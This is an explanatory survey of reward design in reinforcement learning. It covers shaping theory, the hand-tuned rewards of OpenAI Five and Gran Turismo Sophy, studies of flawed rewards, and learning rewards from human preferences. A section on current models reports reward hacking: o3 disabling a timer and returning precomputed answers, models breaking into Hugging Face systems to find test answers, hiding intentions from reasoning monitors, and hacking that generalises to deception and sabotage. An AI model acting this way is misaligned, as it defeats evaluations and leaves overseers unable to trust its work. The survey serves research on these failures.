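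Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that adding the potential to an agent's initial estimates of how good each action is leads to the same updates throughout learning as giving the agent bonuses based on that potential. A potential can therefore be thought of as a first guess at the value function. Experience can correct a bad guess, but worse guesses usually take more experience to correct.

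The ideal guess for the potentials is the value function itself. In the corridor, the values for always stepping right were 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the value at the end was 0. With these as potentials, every step to the right brings a total reward of exactly 0, including the last one, where the 1 for reaching the goal cancels the lost potential. Every step to the left brings a total reward between -0.07 and -0.19. The agent could choose correctly by looking only at the next reward, but a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task.

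In practice, designers have to approximate. One of Ng and colleagues' test environments was a square grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and moved the agent in the intended direction 80% of the time. They reasoned that the agent would get about 0.8 squares closer to the goal per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A position eight squares from the goal therefore has a potential of −10. In chess, the potential could be Shannon's formula or an evaluation that a network has learned from finished games.

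### OpenAI Five's table of rewards

According to *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022), designers rarely use the potential form in practice. Most write bonuses that seem sensible and accept that these may bias the result.

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game *Dota 2* in April 2019, is a well-documented example. Two teams of five characters, called heroes, each try to destroy the other's main building. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions, compared with about 80 moves in chess. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state their goal as the highest probability of beating professional players. The reward they used had 21 entries, including these:

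| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | Whole team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | That hero |
| Gaining a unit of experience | 0.002 | That hero |
| Going from dead to full health | 2 | That hero |
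| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | That hero |

The designers set the reward for killing an enemy at −0.6 because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the total reward would otherwise have been too high. They also made health worth more when a hero has little of it. Falling from full health to half lowers the reward by about 0.56, while falling from half to zero lowers it by about 1.44.

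The designers subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, because otherwise both teams might have found ways to collect rewards together. They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and late events would otherwise dominate learning. After 45 minutes, destroying a barracks earns about 0.6, while winning still earns 5.

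The last adjustment, "team spirit", sets how much heroes share. Each hero receives

(1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward

If one hero earns 1 and the others earn nothing, a τ of 0.3 gives that hero 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. At a τ of 1, each of the five heroes receives 0.2. The designers wanted full sharing in the end, but they started at 0.3 because a hero learns basic skills more easily when its reward depends mostly on its own actions.

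Team members chose the rewards at the start, based on their familiarity with the game. *Dota Reward Function* (dfarhi, 2018), an earlier description of the reward, says that the project's "local Dota experts" set the weights and had changed them only a handful of times. Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping but say the method's guarantees do not apply. For example, a hero keeps the reward for gold after losing the gold.

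They also trained a smaller version that was rewarded only for winning or losing. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. On that scale, random play scores 0, a program with hand-written rules scores about 100, and the version that beat the champions scores 254. A lead of ten points means winning about 85% of games, so the win-only agent easily beat the hand-written program. This surprised the researchers, though the agent needed much more experience than one with the full reward. It played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights later in the game. The reward was not the only difference, because the win-only agent also discounted the future far less steeply, over about an hour instead of three minutes. Without that change, a win would have counted for almost nothing at the start of a game.

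OpenAI reported in 2018 that an earlier one-on-one bot trained about ten times more slowly when rewarded only for winning or losing. It reached a rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best bot trained on the full reward, though 70 was still semi-professional level in that version of the game.

Some of the hand-written bonuses were unnecessary. The one-against-one bot had a special reward for creep blocking, which means slowing down one's own minor troops by standing in their way. A two-against-two agent later learned the trick without the reward. The team also discovered that a bug had been giving agents a large penalty for reaching level 25, though the agents had still beaten good amateurs.

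### Gran Turismo Sophy

A racing game seems to need less explanation than *Dota 2*, because going faster is nearly always better. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent built for the PlayStation game *Gran Turismo Sport*. The agent's main reward was the distance it had travelled along the centre line of the track since the last observation, a tenth of a second earlier. It also received penalties for leaving the track, hitting a wall and letting the tyres slip.

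This worked well when the agent drove alone. The agent learned to get round the track within a few hours, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in the comparison data. The penalty for leaving the track helped it drive faster as well as stay in bounds. Without the penalty, average lap time on one track rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, and the share of laps that stayed within bounds fell from 98% to 90%.

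Rewarding progress alone did not teach the agent to win races. It learned to follow a fast opponent instead of passing, because following earned nearly as much reward without risking a crash. A reward for finishing first would have been hard to learn from, because with the discount the team used, a reward 6.6 seconds away counts for half as much as an immediate one. A reward at the end of a 150-second training episode counts for almost nothing.

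Wurman and colleagues therefore added a bonus for every metre gained on a nearby opponent and an equal penalty for every metre lost. With the bonus alone, the agent could collect reward by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking the same car, a problem similar to the one in the bicycle example. The penalty prevents this. The design also gives the agent a reason to defend its position.

Racing etiquette was the hardest part to specify. Human stewards judge collisions, and their decisions depend on context. The team first tried penalties that assigned blame, but test drivers and stewards found the resulting agents much too aggressive. The team then penalised the agent for every collision, whoever caused it, with an extra penalty for running into the car in front. On the Sarthe circuit, where speeds were highest, a larger penalty for all collisions made the agent timid, so the team instead added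 a separate penalty for collisions that looked unsporting.

The final reward was a hand-tuned sum of up to eight parts, with different weights for each track. At Sarthe, the team left out the tyre penalty, doubled the penalty for leaving the track at two difficult sections, and switched off the overtaking bonus there so that the agent would not cut corners to earn it. Even with this tuning, the team used human judgment rather than the reward to choose the agent that would race. A committee reviewed results and videos of the best candidates, and test drivers raced against them.

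A team of four Sophy agents lost to four leading human drivers by 86 points to 70 in July 2021, then won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. Between the two events, the researchers changed the rewards, the training, the network and the practice opponents, so the improvement cannot be credited to the rewards alone. Peter Wurman, who managed the project, says in Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On* that the researchers had to learn all they could about racing.

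### How much experience can shaping save?

The *Dota 2* comparisons show that shaping can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs, but they do not explain what determines the size of the reduction. One early answer, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes to Laud and DeJong (2003), is the reward horizon. This is the number of decisions between an action and a reward that gives useful information about it. At the ten junctions, the first door has a horizon of ten decisions if only the exit earns reward, and one if every correct door does. With a short horizon, learning time depends on the size of the region that good policies are likely to visit, not the size of the whole environment. Similarly, a chess player can become strong without studying most of the positions that random moves would produce.

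Gupta and colleagues give a more precise account. They assume that the designer can supply a rough estimate Ṽ of each state's best possible value V*, with a known limit on how far it can fall short:

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

where β is at least 1. Suppose β is 2 and the estimate for every state in the left half of a maze is 0.1. Nothing there can be worth more than 0.2, so an agent that has found a route worth 0.5 on the right can ignore the left half.

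Their algorithm uses the estimate Ṽ to cap the agent's own value estimates at βṼ and to scale the exploration bonus, so the agent spends less time on states that look unpromising. They prove that the amount of experience the agent needs then depends mainly on the number of states that the estimate cannot rule out. In their example, the agent starts in the middle of a maze and good shaping removes half of it from the search. General-purpose exploration, by contrast, must visit every state at least once in the worst case.

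The result supports the common practice of putting knowledge into rewards, but it does not cover that practice directly. The proof applies to environments with a limited number of states and to an algorithm that uses the designer's estimates to guide exploration. OpenAI Five and Sophy instead added bonuses to the reward and trained large networks on the total.

Even a bonus that satisfies the theorem can mislead a neural network agent during training. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives an example from a grid with a goal and deadly lava. The potential is the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to start at −1. Halfway there, the best step forward earns a bonus of at most 0.12, but stepping into the lava earns 0.5, because the potential rises from −0.5 to 0, the value required at every end state. The theorem still holds, because the bonuses over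 a whole episode add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal. But an agent that has not yet learned about the goal gets its largest immediate bonus by stepping into the lava.

Adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end states fixes this problem. The agent then earns about 0.11 for the step forward and loses 0.5 for the step into the lava. But it now also loses about 0.88 on the final step into the goal, so it depends more on the task's own reward to make that step attractive. Müller and Kudenko (2025) derived how such a shift can make shaping more effective without changing which states have higher potential. They found that the benefit depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the size of the task's rewards, neither of which appears in the theorem.

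Other recent work extends the theorem or corrects earlier extensions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any bonus into a potential-based one. In 2022, other researchers showed that the converted bonus could still change the best policy, and proposed shrinking the bonuses to zero during training so that the agent finishes by learning from the task's reward alone.

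The potential can also change during training, as long as the terms still cancel. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes shaping a language model's training with a network that predicts how much of an answer remains, and recommends keeping that network fixed. If the network changes, the potential added on reaching a state may differ from the one subtracted on leaving it, unless training uses the same number both times.

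Language models can now write shaping rewards, and they can make the same mistake as the bicycle's designers. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus at every step can encourage an agent to delay finishing. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still make a detour through the milestone more rewarding than the direct route.

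## What hand-built rewards cost in labour and mistakes

Gran Turismo Sophy's team rewrote its collision penalties more than once after watching how the agents drove. Most people who design rewards work by trial and error like this: they write a reward, train an agent, look at the result and change the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

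### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward. All of them had used reinforcement learning in research or passed an in-depth course on it. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. They worked on a version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's food-and-water grid. The agent lives for 200 steps and should be hungry on as few of them as possible. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Participants earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

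A reward of 1 for every step on which the agent was fed, and 0 otherwise, would have worked with any of the available algorithms. Yet 97% of the participants wrote a more complicated reward, and 53% submitted one whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. Most of these faulty rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite corners.

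The main cause was that people scored each situation separately, while the agent maximises a total. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. Each number is a plausible verdict on how well off the agent is at that moment. But suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the furthest this grid allows. Thirst returns after about ten steps on average, so one round of the intended behaviour looks roughly like this:

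| Part of the round | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | 10 | 10 |
| Walking to the water, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −9 |
| Walking back to the food, hungry only | 9 | 2.7 |
| **Total** | **28** | **3.7** |

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.3 per step, or 8.4 in the same time, so the best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat. In the study, 83% of participants reasoned about how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up.

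Even a correct reward may suit only the learning algorithm its designer used. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. When they changed the discount from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). They also compared algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had written. One of these rewards kept an agent fed for about 232,000 of a million steps with the DDQN algorithm, but for only 107 steps with A2C.

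The participants ran into the same problem. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted when used with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the discarded reward kept a DDQN agent fed for about 138,000 steps, and the submitted one for about 1,000.

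The bonus depended on how well each participant's whole set-up performed, so participants were partly following the study's incentives when they fitted the reward to the algorithm. But if a team later switches to a better algorithm, the old reward may no longer work and someone has to tune it again.

### Rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

A four-number reward for a toy grid is among the easiest to design. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them closely. They devised eight checks that anyone can apply to a reward before or after training. A reward that fails any of the first four is flawed, and failing any of the last four is a warning sign.

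| Check | Sign of trouble | What the driving papers showed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving, with no guarantee that it is harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping, and arguably 2 more |
| Order of preference | A clearly worse trip earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 |
| Tolerance of risk | The reward accepts more danger than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Trained agents behave badly because it pays | No catastrophic cases |
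| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something people care about, such as comfort | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | Two parts of the reward measure the same thing | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers tuned the reward until agents performed well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 |

Some of the shaping rewards encouraged cars to stay in the centre of the lane or avoid changing lanes. These are sensible habits, but a driver sometimes has to change lanes to avoid a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight of the papers with shaping, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the reward for the task itself.

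One way to test how a reward ranks outcomes is to compare its scores for a trip that ends in a crash halfway and a car that never leaves its parking space. The paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, used a reward of 1 for each metre of progress and a penalty of 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway earns about 500 and staying parked earns 0, so this reward ranks the crash higher.

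Two of the nine rewards passed this test, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk those two would accept. One was for crossing an intersection. It gave 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. If a safe crossing takes four seconds and the time limit is 20 seconds, the returns are:

| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe crossing | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
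| Crash halfway across | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |
| Waiting until time runs out | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |

Let p be the chance of a safe crossing. Going and waiting are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. The reward therefore favours going whenever the chance of a crash is below 16.5%. For a car that crosses one 20-metre intersection after another, that would allow a crash about every 110 metres. The most cautious of the nine rewards allowed about one crash per kilometre, which is 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

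The nine rewards came from research projects in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, and one was for a racing game. The calculations ignore discounting and rely on assumed speeds and distances. They show how people tend to write rewards, but they don't show how real driverless cars behave.

A designer might also defend a small crash penalty on the grounds that an agent that crashes constantly at first could learn from a large one never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the agent improves. Both remedies add work, but the final reward still reflects how bad a crash is.

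Knox and colleagues think trial and error may explain why they found no catastrophic loopholes, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward. The risk calculation catches faults that a designer may never see if the agent happens to drive well during testing.

### Buying tasks for language models

Developers of language models now pay other companies to do much of this work. In 2026 Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from the industry for Epoch AI. These companies sell training environments with tasks to carry out in them. An environment is the software the model acts on, such as a code repository or an imitation of a website. Each task has a prompt, which is the instruction given to the model, and a grader, which computes the reward. For example, the instruction might be to make a spreadsheet table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the result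 with a reference solution.

Outsourcing is attractive because much of the work is routine. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* points out that copying existing websites takes a lot of ordinary software engineering, which can be slow for an AI developer to do itself. Barber and Denain report these prices:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
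| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, estimates that developers spend around $2,400 on computing for each task during training. A developer who saves $1,000 on a task therefore loses money overall if a faulty grader wastes that computing. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize predicts that spending per task will rise in proportion to spending on computing. The company would benefit from that rise, but its reasoning holds for any buyer whose computing costs more than the task.

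Total spending on environments is uncertain. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. The investment firm Wing VC, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, estimates Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and expects spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $50 million would reach only $250 million. Both reports could be accurate, because the first describes a budget under discussion and the second estimates signed contracts. Either figure is small beside the $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026.

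Keeping quality high is a bigger obstacle to getting more tasks than money is. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed said it became harder as the number of tasks grew. A supplier can find experts fairly easily but then has to manage them, check that they have verified their tasks, and make sure they are not having a language model write the tasks. One researcher complained that many replica websites are so full of bugs that they are useless for training.

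The grader must not reward workarounds that the model finds, and one founder said getting this right takes "many many iterations". A task also has to be the right difficulty. Buyers often want the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, because a task on which every attempt fails gives no learning signal. A task the model never solves may also be impossible, so the supplier needs a second person to check it by solving it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes about 70% of the time, so suppliers must keep making harder tasks as models improve.

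### How a sensible proxy goes wrong

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sorted the mistakes in proxy rewards into three kinds, which they illustrated with a city that wants short commutes and little hard acceleration.

| Mistake | What the designer gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The relative importance of the right outcomes | Too small a penalty for acceleration |
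| Ontological | The measure that stands for an idea | Average speed in place of commuting time |
| Scope | The places or times the measure covers | Speed on highways only, which pushes congestion onto local streets |

Rewarding average speed instead of short commuting times can lead an agent to keep a car off the road, even though the replacement seems harmless. Suppose nine cars are on a highway and the agent controls a tenth, which is waiting to join (the numbers are invented). If the tenth car merges, everyone slows to 20 metres per second, so the average speed is 20. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine continue at 25 and the average is 22.5. The agent gets a higher reward by stopping, although the people in that car never get to work.

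This happened in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulator, but only with larger neural networks. Agents with smaller networks merged, which slowed the traffic slightly. Above a certain network size, agents blocked the ramp instead because this scored higher, and the true reward fell sharply. Testing only the smaller agents would have given no warning of this drop.

Pan and colleagues tried nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulations and made the agents' networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger. In five cases the agents scored badly on the true reward, and in four of those the score dropped suddenly. In one case, a simulated epidemic, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. A more capable agent imposed restrictions early, before people could see signs of infection. This kept both illness and average restrictions low, but would probably have been unpopular.

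The other four proxies did not cause such a failure. In the video game *Riverraid*, for example, the researchers rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting and measured the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, and so also scored more points. Greater capability is dangerous only if the agent can reach situations where the proxy and the goal diverge, and Pan and colleagues had chosen proxies that seemed likely to diverge from the goal.

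### Why so few proxies are immune

A designer might hope to avoid these failures with a proxy that is incomplete but safe. In the three-room house, a proxy that gave a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen seemed safe.

That reward is safe only if the robot makes the same choice every day. Suppose it cleans the attic and kitchen every day, which scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 2 to the owner. It then stops cleaning the kitchen and starts cleaning the bedroom one day in ten, while still cleaning the attic every day. The average proxy reward rises to 1.1, but the average value to the owner falls from 2 to 1.1.

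Skalse and colleagues trace the general result to the way returns add up. An expected return is the sum, over everything the agent does, of how often it does it (counting later occasions for less if there is a discount) multiplied by the reward for doing it:

expected return = Σ frequency × reward

An agent that can act at random can do slightly more of one thing and slightly less of another. Some trade of this kind will raise one of two rewards and lower the other, unless one reward is constant or every trade becomes worthwhile at the same rate under both.

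The result is less severe if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates and corrects a second theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which covers this case. The theorem guarantees that some proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward, as long as the policies' frequencies do not all lie on one straight line. This guarantee is of little use for a neural network, which can change the probability of each action by tiny amounts and so has far more policies than anyone could list.

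The weaker standard in *Correlated Proxies* requires only that training not leave the agent worse than a base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a reward repaired by its method meets this standard, though the agent's behaviour may still be far from ideal.

### Reward hacking in today's models

Language models have hacked rewards and scoring systems in many tests besides the chess games that some agents tampered with. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described a series of cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program disabled the function needed to time it properly, then found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed.

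METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on another set, possibly because o3 could read the whole scoring program there. On one task in that second set, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR was testing o3, not training it, so these scores were not rewards, but METR treats the behaviour as evidence of what had earned reward in training.

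Older agents had no idea what their designers wanted, but o3 often did. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task was what the user intended, and it answered no every time. METR also added instructions to another task, with 20 runs for each version. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

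| Instruction added | Share of runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's researchers | 70% |

A difference of ten percentage points is only two runs, so these results do not show that any of the instructions helped.

By 2026, reward hacking was common enough to make some measurements almost meaningless. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When it excluded the attempts that involved cheating, it got 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error. Sol had the highest detected cheating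 rate of any public model METR had tested with the same software, though METR notes that a task's wording can affect the rate.

Rogero collects other figures from the same year. The coding company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved an existing solution instead of working one out. A programmer at work might do the same, but it counts as cheating here because the test was meant to measure problem-solving. A case from July 2026 is harder to excuse. OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to find answers to tests they were taking.

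In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured a less obvious form of the problem by giving coding agents 30 large programming projects, each with a written specification and visible tests. Hidden tests then checked whether the same features worked together, as the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might try each type of query separately, while the hidden tests combine them. Asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code, one agent instead built a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests.

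Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, so the gap between the two scores shows how much those tests overstated the quality of the work. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in project size. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it is probably ordinary failure, since an agent can honestly try to make features work together and fail. Either way, the developer can't rely on the visible tests to show that the program works.

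Stronger models had smaller gaps in this experiment, which seems to contradict Pan and colleagues. Results in Rogero's overview are also mixed, with more capable models hacking more on some benchmarks and less on others. Both patterns are possible because a stronger model can solve more tasks properly, so it needs to cheat less often, but it can also find exploits that a weaker model would miss.

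A faulty grader can do harm beyond the task it grades, because learning to hack it can change how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *From Shortcuts to Sabotage* (2025), which Rogero summarises, found that models that learned to hack rewards became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

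### Can developers find and patch the hacks?

Once developers find an exploit, they can fix the reward to prevent it. For example, many coding tasks come from real software projects, whose version history may contain the correct solution. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a training environment that blocks attempts to fetch that solution and returns a warning. When the researchers later removed the block, the model did slightly worse. They think it had never learned to use the shortcut effectively, because the shortcut had never worked in training.

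Fixing the environment is safer than punishing the model. METR warns that if developers penalise only the hacks they detect, training will favour hacks they cannot detect. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so developers can monitor that reasoning for signs of cheating. But according to Rogero's summary of an OpenAI experiment, when the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, models learned to hide their intentions and continued to hack. METR therefore recommends using a monitor to find exploits and then correcting the scoring program.

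Finding every case of reward hacking is difficult. METR searched one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two ways, by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. The first method found three cases and the second found four. Only two cases were found by both, so neither method found all five, and there may have been others that both missed.

Some exploits are also hard to foresee. The online digest *Reward Hacking* describes an Anthropic model that ran the same code repeatedly to try to get a lucky timing. The digest adds that people at Anthropic checked every attempt that received the maximum score. This is a reliable safeguard, but it brings back much of the labour that automatic grading was supposed to save.

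Closing a loophole does not stop a model from looking for another. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested coding models in an environment with no internet access and no later versions of the software in its history, so they could not find the answer there. Nearly all of them still searched for it on at least some of the hard tasks, apparently because they had learned elsewhere that searching was worthwhile.

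Anthropic's researchers tried to limit the harm from hacks that nobody has found by using a method called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. When the model finds an exploit, it is then following instructions rather than learning to defy them. Rogero reports that this reduced the wider misbehaviour, but that researchers do not fully understand why it works and have found gaps in the protection.

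People in the industry told Barber and Denain that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, although it remained their main concern about quality. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, found that carefully designed checks suppressed hacking and improved the finished work. It also concluded that no fixed reward function stays effective as models become more capable. Developers have to keep improving the checks during a model's development and test each new one for loopholes.

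## Rewards learned from human demonstrations and comparisons

People repair a hand-written reward after seeing that an agent's behaviour is wrong. Reward learning directly uses this ability to judge behaviour. People demonstrate the behaviour they want or choose between examples of behaviour, and an algorithm searches for a reward that fits their demonstrations or choices.

### Working backwards from behaviour

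Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour, usually a person's demonstrations, and looks for a reward that this behaviour would maximise, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a policy. One advantage over copying the demonstrations is that a reward can also apply in places where nobody gave a demonstration. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have used the method to guide self-driving cars in unfamiliar environments.

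Ng and Russell described the main difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a person in the five-cell corridor always steps right. At least four rewards fit:

| Possible reward | Why stepping right is a best policy | Best policy if the exit moves to cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the exit | It reaches the exit soonest | Step left |
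| −1 for every step | It ends the episode soonest | Step left |
| 1 for a step right, −1 for a step left | It earns 1 every time | Step right, away from the exit |
| 0 for everything | Every policy is equally good | Anything |

Observing more of a person's behavior cannot rule out a reward of 0 for every outcome. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a person who did not care about the outcome could behave in any way, including exactly like someone who did.

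In the original corridor, the other three rewards would all train an agent to step right, so it doesn't matter which one the algorithm picks. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalize this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, where ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. The ambiguity in the corridor is no longer harmless once the exit can move.

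Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the demonstrated policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which at least excludes a reward of 0 everywhere. Roy also describes a Bayesian approach, which assigns a probability to every reward that might explain the behaviour. Neither method adds evidence about what the person wanted, but a second demonstration with the exit on the left would, because it would rule out the reward for stepping right.

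People also make mistakes. If a chess player loses a queen, an observer could conclude that the player wants to win and blundered, or that the player is skilful and wants to lose. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports that inferring what people want from what they do is impossible in general without some assumption about how rational they are. It adds that demonstration can be a slow way to communicate. Someone who wants coffee at eight every morning would rather say so than make it for several days while a robot watches.

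### Learning from choices

Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate. Few people could steer every joint of a one-legged robot through a backflip, but most can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which clip they preferred.

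To turn choices into rewards, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B as

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r(A) is the total reward that the reward model predicts for clip A. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference matters, so totals of 102 and 101 give the same answer. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo scale in chess. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

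Researchers fit the reward model by adjusting its predictions to make the choices people made more probable. If people shown the same two clips chose A seven times out of ten, the best-fitting gap between the clips' predicted rewards would be ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If they always chose A, a larger gap would always fit better, so researchers add a penalty or other limit to keep the predictions moderate.

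The full method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary learning algorithm trains its policy on the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. The system selects pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, and a person chooses between them.
3. The reward model trains on all the choices so far.

Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and mostly asked people to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed. This saved effort in some tasks, but in others it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

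### The backflip

In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. The robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in the background, so the reward model allowed a small amount of human feedback to guide much more training.

For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand:

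backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

The hand-built reward also produced a backflip, but the researchers thought it looked much less elegant. This is only one example, and the researchers both gave the feedback and judged the result. Still, it's hard to see how anyone would arrive at a weight of 0.3 for height except by trial and error.

They also tested the method on tasks with a known reward that they hid from the agent. With 700 human comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In *Qbert*, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game *Enduro*, an agent trained on human feedback outperformed one trained on the game's own score with a comparable algorithm,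 because people shaped the reward by favoring any progress towards passing another car, without having to write a formula for it.

In *Pong*, a reward model trained only on feedback about the agent's early behaviour sometimes taught it to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The early comparisons had not covered enough of the game. In another task, a robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers added lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

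### From robots to chat models

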